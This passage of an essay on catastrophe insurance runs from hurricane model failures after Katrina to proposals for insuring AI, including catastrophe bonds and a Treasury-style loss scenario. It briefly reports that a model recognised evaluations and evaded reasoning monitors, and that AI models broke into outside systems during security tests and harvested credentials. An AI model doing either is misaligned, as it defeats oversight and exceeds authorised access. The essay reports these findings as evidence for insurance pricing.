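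## Poor input data, shared models and how errors were corrected

Even if modellers could predict how courts would interpret every policy, they would still need to know what the policies insured. After Hurricane Katrina, vendors examined the property records that insurers had been entering into their models and found that many were badly wrong.

### Undervalued buildings and floating casinos

AIR Worldwide (2005) examined commercial records from insurers with more than half of the American property market. For nine out of ten buildings, the recorded replacement value, meaning the cost of rebuilding, was well below what the firm's construction specialists estimated. Companies' average values ranged from 20% to 80% of those estimates. Some companies had apparently entered the policy limit instead of the building's value. Insurance Journal quoted David LaLonde of AIR as saying that a value of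 $25 per square foot was plainly wrong, "but that was in a lot of databases".

Damage curves give losses as a share of a building's value, so recording too low a value reduces the modelled loss. Suppose an insurer records a $10 million warehouse at $4 million and sells a policy with a $4 million limit. If a storm destroys the warehouse, the insurer pays $4 million, as modelled. But if the storm does 20% damage, the repairs cost $2 million and the model predicts $800,000. The limit doesn't reduce that loss, and most buildings in a hurricane's path suffer only partial damage.

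Most of the companies also had no record of the construction type or the building's use for more than a third of their policies. When the construction is unknown, the model assumes whatever is typical of the area. LaLonde said entering the real construction could raise the estimate by 50% to 80%. Many policies that covered several sites gave only one address, often the head office, so a chain of beach hotels run from Atlanta would enter the model as a group of buildings in Atlanta.

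The best-known errors involved the casinos of the Mississippi coast, which floated on barges because state law did not allow them on land. Insurers had often classified them as normal buildings, according to Business Insurance's *Historic storm helped improve, promote catastrophe models*. The casino company Harrah's had $1.5 billion of property insurance losses from the hurricanes of 2005, and its barge casinos were beyond repair, according to Treasury & Risk's *Climate change* (2006). Some insurers knew that the casinos floated, but confidence in the models encouraged them to add the casinos to policies for hotels on land. "Underwriting gave too much credit to the model and the engineering," one speaker said in InsuranceNewsNet's *Commercial Market Reassessed, Remains Strong Following Katrina*. Engineers had designed many of the casinos for surges of 12 to 16 feet, but Katrina's surge passed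 25 feet in places.

Vendors had an interest in blaming the data rather than their models, and AIR also sold building valuations. RMS called insurers' records "outdated, incomplete, poorly resolved and miscoded", according to Canadian Underwriter's *Katrina indicates shortfalls of cat models*. But nobody seems to have defended the $25 warehouse valuations. Karen Clark, who ran AIR at the time, later wrote in Carrier Management that miscoded casinos explained only part of the shortfall.

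### Who gains from a low value

Twenty years after Katrina, Clark told Naik that commercial property data was still astoundingly poor. She said it stays that way because higher values would mean higher modelled losses and probably higher premiums.

A customer who undervalues a building pays less for insurance, and the broker keeps a happy customer. An insurer that insists on accurate values will quote a higher price than a rival that doesn't, and may lose the business. The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party notes this reluctance to "rock the boat" by asking for better data than competitors do. Low values also make an insurer appear to need less reinsurance. Some policies reduce the payment to a customer who has undervalued a building, which should discourage the practice, but the insurer has to enforce that clause against its own customers after a disaster.

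Rating agencies, which judge whether insurers can pay their claims, could demand better data. PropertyCasualty360's *How can rating agencies better gauge carrier cat risk exposure* (2011) reports that A. M. Best was then basing its ratings on different models and model versions, with no independent check on the data. It says that differences in models and data typically change loss estimates by 100% to 200% or more. The agencies say they adjust for these differences, but it is hard to see how they could know how much to adjust.

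Insurers can undervalue houses as well. Six Louisiana insurers failed because they had too little reinsurance for Hurricane Ida in 2021, although rating agencies had considered it enough. The Louisiana Legislative Auditor's *Financial Condition of the Residential Property Insurance Market* (2022) puts their losses at about $1.3 billion, $138 million more than their reinsurance and surplus combined. The auditor blames the storm's path, the pandemic's effect on building costs and, possibly, insurers that had covered homes for too little. When the state's insurer of last resort took over policies from failed companies, it insured one house for $351,000 instead of $200,000 and another for $737,600 instead of $512,800. The auditor picked these examples, so they may not be typical, and part of the gap may be recent inflation. But about 12% more money would have covered the six companies' claims,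 so even much smaller errors in house values could have mattered.

### Few vendors and shared mistakes

Each insurer makes its own mistakes in its property records, but a flaw in a vendor's model affects all of that vendor's clients at once. The working party's 2015 white paper is about this risk from shared models. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute wrote it with the insurer Amlin and people from brokers, vendors, a rating agency and the Bank of England.

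Suppose 100 insurers each rely on a model with a 5% chance of a flaw serious enough to ruin them in a bad year. If each has its own model and the flaws are unrelated, about five insurers fail in a bad year, and the chance that more than 15 fail is less than one in 10,000. If all 100 use the same model, there is a 95% chance that none fails and a 5% chance that all do. The average number of failures is the same, but if all 100 fail together, no insurer is left to take over their policies.

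The white paper argues that the insurance business drifts towards the second case. Models are expensive to build, so a few vendors supply nearly everyone. Richard Trubshaw, an underwriter at Lloyd's, complained in 2007 that people were basing their strategies on a single model with an 80% share of the market. *Blind Faith* (Leonard, 2015) reports Trubshaw's example of a Category 5 hurricane striking Houston. His syndicate estimated $93 billion and Lloyd's $96 billion, but one of the largest vendors estimated $42 billion.

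Insurers that buy a model have less reason to employ people who could question it. The white paper compares their staff to airline pilots who lose their skills because the autopilot does the flying. Many models are also closed, so a user sees a model's results but not how it calculated them.

Capital rules also encourage insurers to copy each other's assumptions, because doing so makes the rules easier to meet. Under Solvency II, an insurer can calculate how much capital it needs with its own model if the regulator approves it. The regulator may look hardest at models with unexpected results. The insurer must document the model well enough to justify it to an outsider, which discourages reliance on judgement that has little written evidence behind it. It must also use the model in its main decisions, which leaves less room for a second opinion.

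Governments can spread an error too. According to Leonard, a model had to adopt the official view of earthquake risk to be commercially viable in Japan, and that view ruled out a magnitude 9. The vendors who left out an earthquake like Tohoku therefore did not make that mistake independently. J. B. Crozet of Amlin said that anyone who disagreed with the US Geological Survey about American earthquakes would struggle to sell a model.

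People also look for errors mainly when a result surprises them, which the white paper calls asymmetric error checking. If insurers question every estimate that seems too high and accept those that seem too low, the corrections gradually lower the model's estimates. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote both the white paper and the argument about flawed reasoning and tiny probabilities, gave Leonard an example from weather forecasting. When the storm Lothar approached Europe in 1999, a German forecasting system rejected readings outside the range it was set to accept, and the public warning was inadequate.

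The white paper contains no case of an insurance market collapsing because of a shared model. Its main precedent is the mortgage crisis of 2007 and 2008, when investors relied on much the same models, which the credit rating agencies had endorsed. The near-term hurricane forecasts are a closer precedent, since all three large vendors' estimates were too high. Nobody went bankrupt as a result, but if the estimates had been too low by as much, the kind of collapse the white paper warns about might have happened.

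### A scorecard and other remedies

The working party designed a scorecard that insurers can use to judge their own habits. An insurer scores itself on ten factors from 0 (best) to 5 (worst), and the weighted scores add up to a total between 0 and 100.

| Factor | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reliance on one model or method | 14 |
| Concentration in one type of risk | 14 |
| Business in markets where competition pushes prices far below the technical price | 14 |
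| Choice of fewer than three suppliers or methods | 11 |
| Reports produced too often for anyone to review them | 10 |
| Data less detailed than the model needs | 9 |
| Choosing a model for reasons other than its quality | 9 |
| Data not from first-hand sources | 7 |
| Results that look normal and go unchecked | 7 |
| Poor documentation and control | 5 |

In the white paper's invented example, a company has one available supplier and scores 61.6. A year later, new vendors cover 40% of its business, which lowers the score by 4.4 points. But the company has also put three-quarters of its risk into one category, which adds 2.8 points. Some smaller changes bring the final score to 57.8.

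The working party based the weights on simulations, a small study of underwriters and its own opinions, because there is no record of past failures to fit them to. It advises against using the score to compare or regulate companies, since people would then try to improve the score instead of reducing the risk.

The white paper's other suggestions don't need a score. Regulators could run an exercise in which a major model turns out to have a major flaw. Staff could practise working without the model and check some ordinary-looking results at random. An insurer could also identify the mildest disaster that would ruin it, which doesn't require a probability. The white paper recommends that regulators tolerate well-argued differences between models, though it acknowledges that diversity has limits. Separate teams of programmers who write the same software independently tend to make similar errors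 in the same places.

Using different methods probably helps more than adding vendors. Crozet described a colleague whose back-of-the-envelope estimate of a terrorism risk roughly matched the result of an elaborate model.

### Florida's review of hurricane models

Florida has had an expert commission to review hurricane models since 1995, the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology. By law, it must revise its standards every odd-numbered year (*Hurricane Standards Report of Activities*, 2025). Reviewers also visit the vendors. They spent five days on Verisk's model in March and April 2025, with Verisk's engineers and managers and an outside peer reviewer taking part (*Professional Team Report*, 2025). The commission currently accepts models from seven vendors, including a public model from Florida International University, Insurance Journal reports. Insurers must apply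 the commission's standards when they ask for approval of their prices, but the state's insurance regulators decide whether to approve them (*Fla. Stat. 627.0628*).

The commission's objections to RMS's near-term model seem justified in hindsight, but the white paper's criticism of capital rules applies to this kind of review too. A vendor with an unorthodox method has to satisfy a panel whose standards reflect accepted methods, so the review may catch blunders but discourage the different approaches that would reveal a shared mistake. With seven accepted models available, an insurer may also prefer the one that supports the price it wants. A 2023 law lets insurers average two or more models, which makes them less dependent on one vendor but gives them more results to choose from. An insurer can also run an accepted model on bad property data.

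### What the storms corrected

Vendors corrected many of their errors, mostly after storms had exposed them. The 2004 and 2005 hurricane seasons produced "unprecedented quantities" of detailed claims data, according to a presentation by AIR Worldwide (2009). Modellers could compare predicted damage with the claims for each type of building and cover.

Comparisons like these reveal sources of loss that no one had thought to price. InsuranceNewsNet's *Property/Casualty Insurers Applying Lessons Learned From Hurricane Katrina* reports that screened pool enclosures, which are common in Florida and cost $10,000 to $50,000, accounted for 15% to 20% of losses in the hurricanes it discusses. Homes with an enclosure had claims up to 35% higher.

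Robert Muir-Wood of RMS reviews the main learning years in *The lessons from "last year's" catastrophes*:

| Season | What the storms revealed | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Hurricanes come in clusters | Models simulate several linked storms in one season |
| 2005 | Flood defences can fail before water tops them, and a Category 3 storm can carry a Category 5 surge | More pessimistic assumptions about defences, detailed ocean models, and five separate causes of rising costs after an event |
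| 2008 | Poor building quality in the area Hurricane Ike hit, and waves, not wind, did most of the damage to offshore platforms | No specific change given |
| 2012 | Hospitals and businesses kept vital equipment in basements, and Hurricane Sandy hit marine and property insurance together | Flood models would have to record what is in basements |
| 2017 | A stalled hurricane can drop several days of rain in one place | No specific change given, as losses this large were already in the models |

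Muir-Wood concludes that the pace of learning has slowed because the models now cover more of what happens. This is partly a vendor's view of its own product. A year like 2017 can also be unsurprising in total but contain many surprises in its details. He also says the climate is already changing which extremes are possible.

Claims data correct damage estimates much better than frequency estimates, because one hurricane provides damage data on many thousands of houses but is only one observation of how often hurricanes occur. According to the president of the Reinsurance Association of America in *Katrina spurs risk modelling rethink across US insurance sector*, vendors reportedly raised the frequency of Florida hurricanes by 60% and their severity by 40% after 2005. If the two increases multiply, the expected loss more than doubled. The 2004 and 2005 claims could support a change in severity,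 but two bad seasons were weak evidence for a 60% change in frequency.

Europe had a similar experience in 1999, when the storms Lothar and Martin struck within 36 hours of each other. Models had rated them as 100-year and 30-year events. The chief executive of the reinsurer SCOR then announced that they were really 30-year and seven-year events, as Leonard recounts. The new figures may well have been better, but they cut the estimated return periods by a factor of three or four based on two storms.

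### Insolvencies after Andrew and Katrina

If the repairs worked, fewer insurers should have failed in later hurricanes. Milliman counts no insolvencies after Katrina and credits the models. A. M. Best counts impairments, a broader category that includes any company whose finances led a state regulator to take official action. As of April 2006, it knew of 16 from Andrew and Hurricane Iniki, which hit Hawaii the same year, and none from the 2005 hurricanes, according to PropertyCasualty360's *2005 impairments at record low* (2006).

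Business Insurance's *Number of impaired insurers down* (2007) reports that 15 insurers became impaired in 2006, and that A.M. Best named the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 as the leading cause for most of them. Two-thirds belonged to two groups, Poe and Vesta. That is still a good result given that losses were much larger than Hurricane Andrew's, but Best attributed it mainly to stronger capital. American property and casualty insurers ended 2005 with a surplus of $427.1 billion, up 9.2% in a year of record catastrophe losses, according to ISO's *Sound risk management, strong investment results* (2006). Models may have contributed to that strength by helping insurers decide how much capital and reinsurance to hold.

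Small local insurers have failed in large numbers since then, while models were in everyday use. Twelve that sold homeowners' cover in Louisiana became insolvent between July 2021 and February 2023 (Willard 2023, *Louisiana insurers pay out more than $23bn*). The rating agency Demotech had rated all twelve, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Small insurers are growing in Louisiana*. Florida's problems with lawsuits contributed to some of these failures, but a rating agency's mistake can affect many insurers at once, just as a mistake in a shared model can.

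### What correction needed

Hurricane models improved because insurers could survive the events that proved the models wrong. By the end of 2005 the industry had more money than before Katrina, and it kept buying models and paying for better ones. Hurricanes also came often enough to test the models. AIR's presentation lists more than two dozen that caused American losses between 1995 and 2008. Insurers gave vendors their claims files, so a vendor could learn from several companies' losses in the same storm. Most property policies last a year, so insurers could update their prices with corrected estimates fairly quickly.

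Without that feedback, an insurer that charges too little can win customers for years before the losses arrive. The white paper predicts, as Clark did in 1986, that rivals will cut their prices too. Sandberg (2015) writes in *All models are wrong, some are useful* that a successful career in predicting risk may just reflect good luck in avoiding rare disasters.

### Who holds the data on AI

An insurer covering harm from AI would need to know which AI models its customers use, for what, and how much the systems can do without a person's approval. A form that asks only whether a firm uses AI would put an accountant who drafts emails with a chatbot in the same class as one whose AI agent pays suppliers. That would repeat the mistake made with the floating casinos. Some firms could not answer a more detailed form accurately because employees use tools that managers don't know about. Others,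 like building owners, would have a reason to understate their exposure if a full answer raised their premium.

AI could produce far better exposure data than buildings do, because the developer's computers handle every request. An insurer with access to usage records could see how many of its customers depended on one model and what they used it for. But developers hold those records and may be reluctant to share them, because they have promised customers privacy, have trade secrets to protect, and could face lawsuits in which victims' lawyers use whatever they hand over. Hurricane insurers owned their claims files and could give them to any vendor, whereas an AI insurer would have the claim but not the developer's logs.

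Claims files can also record the wrong cause of a loss. After Katrina, flood, fire, vandalism and looting all damaged a shopping mall in Louisiana, and a claims adviser told the panel on which LaLonde spoke that people cared more about settling than about recording the right cause. Most AI cover is silent, meaning the policy doesn't mention AI, so a hospital's claim over a faulty AI summary may be recorded as ordinary malpractice. If so, the insurer could pay for AI failures for years without knowing how many there were.

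California's SB 53 requires frontier AI developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, which will publish anonymised summaries. Insurers could use these summaries to learn what kinds of failure occur, but probably not which businesses were harmed or how much they lost.

Few outsiders can fill the gap. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist write that good risk models for frontier AI are missing and that only a handful of start-ups and non-profits are working on them. They have a stake in the matter, as two of them founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and the third advises it. The company is developing safety standards, audits and risk models for insurers. Combining the three makes sense in a new market, but if most insurers came to rely on one such firm, an error in its standard could pass through its audits and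 into those insurers' prices. With hurricanes, insurers supplied the data and vendors supplied the model, so each could blame the other for errors, sometimes correctly.

### Small claims and tests

AI policies can follow the yearly cycle that helped insurers correct errors about hurricanes, and most insurers could survive the AI losses seen so far. A developer can also fix the hazard by changing its system, which nobody can do to a hurricane. But these fixes make last year's claims less useful, because customers may no longer be using the systems those claims involved. And if a catastrophe ruined the developer and its insurers, they could not use anything they learned from it.

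Frequency is the hardest condition to meet. Small AI claims may soon be plentiful, and insurers will learn a good deal from them about wrong refunds, invented citations and copyright. These claims may also make estimates of the largest losses look better founded than they are. Suppose insurers record 1,000 AI claims above $100,000 in a year, and the sizes fit the fat-tailed formula that Kousky and Cooke use, with an α of 1.2. Extending the curve gives about a 1-in-63 yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion. With that many claims, the statistical margin of error is fairly narrow, from about 1 in 32 to 1 in 125.

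The calculation assumes that billion-dollar losses come from the same process as small ones. The assumption is a reasonable start for wind damage, because a strong hurricane damages roofs in much the same way as a weaker one. It was wrong for New Orleans, where losses depended on whether the levees held. We could learn nothing from a thousand disputes over chatbots about an AI system that helps someone attack a power grid, however well the curve fitted.

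Tests could supply some of the missing experience. Developers can put a system through thousands of staged emergencies, and insurers could ask to see every result. Engineers learn about buildings in a similar way, but an AI model, unlike a roof in a wind tunnel, might behave differently because it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reported increased signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

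An insurer that sets its price from test results assumes that the model behaves the same way outside tests. A model that recognises a test might behave worse outside it, but recognition doesn't prove this, and the size of any difference is unknown. The insurer could check its assumption against records of how the system behaves in ordinary use, if the developer agreed to share them.

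## Attempts to put a price on AI catastrophe

The reinsurer Munich Re already relies on tests to insure some AI systems. One of its policies covers the performance of a tool that screens mortgage applications, and CSIS reports that Munich Re did its own evaluation of the tool. This can work for a narrow task because an insurer can run the tool on thousands of old applications, count the mistakes and promise to pay if the error rate in use goes above an agreed level. The test gives the insurer a frequency it would otherwise need years of claims to learn. Munich Re has sold cover of this kind since 2018, mainly against model drift, in which a system makes more mistakes as conditions change from those in its training data.

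There are no past AI catastrophes to test a frontier model on. Insurers have mostly avoided the risk of one, and the people who have tried to price it have borrowed methods used to model hurricane and terrorism risk.

### What insurers sell

Of the 26 insurance items that Leung and colleagues compared, 14 cover AI explicitly. The others are exclusions or older kinds of policy that don't mention AI. Insurers advertise their AI cover for quite different things:

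| Insurer | Main emphasis |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | A system's performance getting worse |
| Armilla and parts of the Lloyd's market | Invented output and broader AI liability |
| Tokio Marine Kiln and CFC | Intellectual property and technology errors |
| Apollo ibott | Liability for autonomous systems |
| Coalition | Fake audio and video, and AI-assisted cyberattacks |

Leung and colleagues worked from public descriptions, so the contracts may cover less than those descriptions suggest. The market is growing. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026, and Trout, who works for a start-up in the field, lists several start-ups that compete to help insurers price AI risk.

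Insurance cover for AI companies is still small. Specialist policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that OpenAI has about $300 million of cover, though one person familiar with the policy said the real figure was much lower. Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors came to $1.5 billion, five times the higher figure for OpenAI. CSIS writes that Anthropic is paying it from its own balance sheet. Semafor reports that only some of the money is Anthropic's own, and *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not pay for all of it, so insurers probably paid part. In either case, insurance did not cover the full cost of a lawsuit that was far short of a catastrophe.

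Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer coverage limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry builds shared data, standards and catastrophe models. They doubt that insurers can succeed with the usual approach of selling a little cover and expanding it as claims accumulate, because the length of task that AI agents can complete on their own is, they write, doubling about every four months, or growing eightfold during a one-year policy. They propose using test scores in place of claims data and having insurers work with developers to track how customers use AI models. For the largest disasters, which they don't expect ordinary policies to cover, they suggest catastrophe bonds, government help and a mutual (an insurer that its customers own) for frontier AI developers.

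### Three failed tests of insurability

Insurers have long judged new risks against a list of criteria that Berliner published in 1982. The criteria include whether losses happen by chance, how large the largest could be, how often losses occur, how much the customer knows that the insurer doesn't, and whether customers would pay the necessary premium. In 2025 the Geneva Association found that generative AI fails three of the nine outright, according to CSIS. (CSIS says in one place that five more are under strain, and in another that all six are.)

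AI catastrophe is hard to insure for three reasons. First, nobody knows the maximum possible loss. An insurer can cap its own loss with a policy limit, which is one reason limits are so low. Second, the frequency of losses is hard to estimate. Third, insurers cannot see which models a customer runs, what it uses them for, or whether the safeguards it describes exist.

CSIS considers the lack of information the most fundamental of the three problems and expects the others to become easier to fix once insurers solve it. That is probably right for everyday mistakes, where better information about customers would soon lead to better prices, but it is less convincing for catastrophes. In the case of Katrina, better property records would have shown insurers that the casinos floated, but no property record could have shown how often the levees would fail.

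A risk that fails a criterion can still become insurable. Terrorism would have failed the frequency test in 2001 and would fail it today, but insurers sell a good deal of terrorism cover because the government has agreed to share the largest losses.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies publish before selling shares to the public. Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026) reports that more than 90 pages, about a third of the filing, describe risks. Anthropic warns in the filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents, the latter quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026).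 EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm.

The risk disclosures in Anthropic's S-1 are weak evidence about the size of the risk. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so they have a reason to mention everything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic instead played the danger down. The disclosures are better evidence about the insurance market, because Anthropic buys insurance and knows what coverage it can get.

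Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's reading. That would cover the copyright settlement many times over and, on paper, the $100 billion of direct damage in Trout and colleagues' example. But Mowshowitz also counts roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power, and Mills reports that some of these contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. After a disaster, Anthropic could lose customers and still owe those payments. It also raised the money to build AI, not to hold in reserve for claims as an insurer does, and victims would have to compete for it with the company's other creditors.

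### How an AI catastrophe bond would work

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes that AI developers get cover from investors instead of insurers. A developer would set up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, to sell bonds and keep the investors' money in safe assets. Each year the developer would pay the investors a coupon, much like an insurance premium. If a disaster met the conditions written into the bond, known as the trigger, the vehicle would release some or all of the money to pay for the harm, and the investors would lose that amount. Otherwise, they would get their money back when the bond ended.

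Reti and Weil also want the coupon to depend on an independent Catastrophic Risk Index that scores each developer's safety practices, with a higher coupon for developers that score badly. Investors would not buy the bonds unless developers published risk measurements and submitted to outside audits. Regulators could also require every frontier developer to have a minimum amount of this cover.

Reti and Weil set the price by adding the expected loss to a multiple of itself:

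coupon = expected loss + risk multiple × expected loss.

They estimate an expected loss of 2% of the investors' money a year and a risk multiple of 4 to 6, which puts the coupon between 2% + 4 × 2% = 10% and 2% + 6 × 2% = 14%. If any disaster would take all the money, a 2% expected loss means about one disaster every 50 years. They do not explain how they arrived at the 2%.

The AI bond proposal describes multiples of 2 to 5 as normal for existing catastrophe bonds. But the market usually defines the multiple as the whole coupon divided by the expected loss, which gives the AI bond a multiple of 5 to 7 and makes its price more generous than the proposal's figures suggest. The price looks less generous when compared with hurricane bonds. By Nakada's formula, investors before 2011 charged 9% for a bond with a 2% expected loss. The AI bond would pay one to five points more than that, for a hazard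 with four years of records instead of a century.

### How wrong the 2% could be

Leaving aside interest on the money in the vehicle, investors break even if the true expected loss equals the coupon. That happens when the true figure is five times the estimate at a 10% coupon, and seven times at 14%. Earlier estimates in insurance and elsewhere have been too low by these amounts:

| Estimate | Later figure | Later ÷ estimate |
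|---|---|---|
| Expected loss on hurricane bonds before RMS version 11 | Roughly doubled | 2 |
| Hurricane Andrew, talk at Lloyd's that morning: $6 billion | $15.5 billion | 2.6 |
| Hurricane Katrina, middle of EQECAT's first range: $13 billion | $41.1 billion | 3.2 |
| Typhoon Jebi, middle of RMS's first range: $4.25 billion | About $15 billion | 3.5 |
| Hurricane Irma, cost to Florida's reinsurance fund as forecast in 2018: $2 billion | $7.5 billion | 3.8 |
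| Yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic, median specialist: 0.3% | 1.5% if AI passed a virology test | 5 |
| Yearly chance of a meltdown per nuclear reactor: 1 in a million | About 2 in 10,000 | 200 |

An error like the ones for Katrina or Jebi could use up the whole margin on a 10% coupon, although the coupon appears large enough to absorb every error except the nuclear one. The hurricane and typhoon rows from Andrew to Irma measure errors in the size of a loss, but a bond's investors depend on the chance that a loss reaches the trigger. With the fat-tailed formula that Kousky and Cooke use, if every loss is three times as large as the model predicted, the chance of passing any given threshold rises by a factor of 3^α, which is 3.7 if α is 1.2 and 5.2 if α is 1.5.

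The epidemic row is more worrying because an AI system seems to have met the condition for the fivefold rise before the study came out. Catastrophe bonds typically last about three years, and a jump of that size in the first year would eliminate the investors' entire margin at a 10% coupon. A floating coupon would help only if the index reflected the change quickly and the contract let the coupon rise enough.

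The nuclear comparison is unfair to Reti and Weil, because an estimate of 2% can't be 200 times too low. If it were even 50 times too low, the disaster would be certain. The true figure could also easily be lower than 2%, since the hurricane vendors' forecasts after 2005 were four times too high.

Investors would be slow to learn whether the estimated risk was too high or too low. If the true chance of losing everything were 10% a year, a three-year bond would still have a 73% chance of paying in full, so most buyers would conclude that they had been well paid for a small risk.

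### What $500 million would cover

Reti and Weil suppose that five developers would each pay about $10 million a year. The combined $50 million would cover a 14% coupon on $357 million of investors' money, or a 10% coupon on $500 million. They call this a floor and think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

Anthropic's copyright settlement alone was three to four times the starting amount for all five developers. California's law on frontier AI treats property damage above $1 billion as catastrophic, so the bond would cover at most half of the smallest such disaster. It would cover about half of one percent of Trout and colleagues' $100 billion example. Covering the full $100 billion at the same rates would cost developers $10 billion to $14 billion a year. That is a lot of money but conceivable for companies of this size, since Anthropic took in $16.8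 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Finding investors willing to risk $100 billion on one kind of event would be much harder.

A company with $131 billion on hand has little need for a $100 million share of a bond. The better argument for starting small is that the bond would establish a price for safety, but the differences in price would be small. If the safest developer paid 10% and the least safe paid 14%, each for $100 million of cover, the difference would be $4 million a year. Reti and Weil themselves say that developers spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance. If the market grew to $5 billion, or $1 billion each, the difference would be $40 million, which would matter to a finance department but would hardly determine whether a developer released a model.

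Reti and Weil acknowledge that an AI disaster would probably also lower technology share prices, and they suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against those shares. This protection is expensive. An investor with $100 million in the bonds who expects a disaster to cut share prices by 30% would have to bet against $333 million of shares to recover the whole loss. If the shares rose 20% in a year without a disaster, the bet would lose $67 million, while the coupon would bring in only $10 million to $14 million. The bet therefore suits few investors except those who already think the shares are overpriced.

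### Deciding when the bond pays

Reti and Weil describe three kinds of trigger, and each runs into a problem that insurers have met before.

A bond could pay when a court awards damages above some amount. This would tie the payment to legal responsibility, but litigation can be slow, as it was for Silverstein and his insurers, who spent almost six years litigating over the World Trade Center. During a delay that long, victims would be without the money, and investors would not know whether they would get it back.

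A parametric trigger pays when a measurement passes a set level, as some hurricane bonds do with wind speed or air pressure. Payment is fast and hard to dispute, but the measurement may not match the harm. A bond that paid only for a Category 4 landfall in Louisiana would have paid nothing for Katrina. Reti and Weil's example of a trigger for AI is a system gaining access, on its own, to more than a set amount of resources. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models got into real outside systems during security tests, and that one of them gained administrator access, collected more credentials and changed settings. Depending on the level set, investors in a bond with such a trigger could have lost everything over incidents that did little damage. A model that gave slightly wrong medical advice for a year would never reach that level, even if it hurt many people.

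The remaining option is an index trigger, which pays when the whole industry's losses from AI pass a threshold. Nobody then has to prove which developer was at fault, though Reti and Weil accept that sharing the cost would weaken each developer's reason to be careful. Somebody still has to add up the losses, and estimates for the CrowdStrike outage fell on both sides of $1 billion, so a trigger at that level would have led to a dispute over whether it had been met. Insurers may also have recorded many AI losses as ordinary malpractice or property claims.

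One proposal combines a measurement, which moves the money into escrow (a locked account), with a later court decision on whether to release it. This would protect investors from false alarms, but it would bring back the delay of waiting for a court, and it would pay nothing for a disaster that the measurement missed.

### What investors' money solves

The bond fixes some of the problems with hurricane insurance. The small Florida insurers that failed after Andrew had promised more than they could pay, whereas the bond's vehicle holds the full payout before a disaster happens. Investors can't lose more than they put in, so loss creep and lawsuits can exhaust the bond but cannot bankrupt its holders. For investors, this cap also deals with one of the Geneva Association's three objections, that nobody can estimate the maximum loss, but it does not help victims.

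The frequency of AI catastrophes remains a guess. An error in the index might also misprice every bond, because all of them would take their prices from it. That is a greater concentration than hurricane model vendors have ever had. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re considers standard benchmarks, which measure accuracy on fixed datasets, poorly suited to underwriting, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*. Reti and Weil would instead use tests of dangerous abilities from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. These tests are closer to what investors need to know, although some models can now detect when they are being tested.

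A score for a single developer may also miss the danger from other developers' models. Britain's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on hacking tests as Anthropic's Mythos, Risk & Insurance reports. Anthropic restricted Mythos, while models with similar abilities were publicly available. Anthropic would probably score better on an index for that restriction, and it should, because the restriction lowers the chance that Anthropic causes a disaster. But it does much less to lower the chance that some AI model helps cause one, which is the risk that investors in a bond with an industry-wide trigger would bear.

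### The Treasury's yearly terrorism scenario

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose estimating the size of the loss before setting a price. They model their proposal on an exercise that the US Treasury runs as part of its terrorism insurance programme, in which the government shares the largest losses with insurers. Each year the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them. A statistical contractor collects the answers and gives the Treasury anonymous totals. The Treasury has run 11 of these data calls, with a new scenario each year since at least 2020.

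Since 2017 insurers have had to take part unless they earn less than $10 million from the relevant kinds of cover, and at least 90% respond. More than 700 are estimated to have taken part in 2017. Lloyd's runs a similar exercise for its own market, in which 57 firms took part in 2023.

In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and explode it over several data centres in Virginia. At about the same time, they attack a large cloud provider with malware. The Treasury gives insurers the coordinates of the crash and the kinds of buildings it hits, and has them assume that the cloud service returns within a week. Insurers estimate property damage, economic losses and disability claims, then work out how much each would pay within its deductible and above it, and how much the government would owe.

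The answers draw on information that outsiders don't have. S&P Global puts the insurable value of the largest data centre projects at $20 billion to $30 billion per site, more than it expects insurers to cover in full. If the plane destroyed three such sites, an outsider could value the property at $60 billion to $90 billion, but only the insurers would know how much of that they had agreed to cover.

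The largest figure Carpenter and colleagues cite is more than $240 billion in total losses, for a hypothetical attack on nuclear power plants that releases a lot of radioactive material. The September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion in 2001 dollars.

### Severity without probability

The exercise, as Carpenter and colleagues describe it, includes no probability for the attack, so the $240 billion loss cannot be converted into a price. If the yearly chance of such an attack is 1 in 1,000, the average loss is $240 million a year. If it is 1 in 100,000, the average loss is $2.4 million a year. Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe differ by more than this factor of 100, as the earlier comparison of forecasters showed.

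A cost estimate is still useful for deciding what to prevent, even without a probability. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and would entirely prevent a $240 billion disaster. It pays for itself if the disaster's yearly chance is more than 1 in 2,400. Officials would only need to know whether the chance is above that threshold, and experts who disagree widely about the exact number may agree on that.

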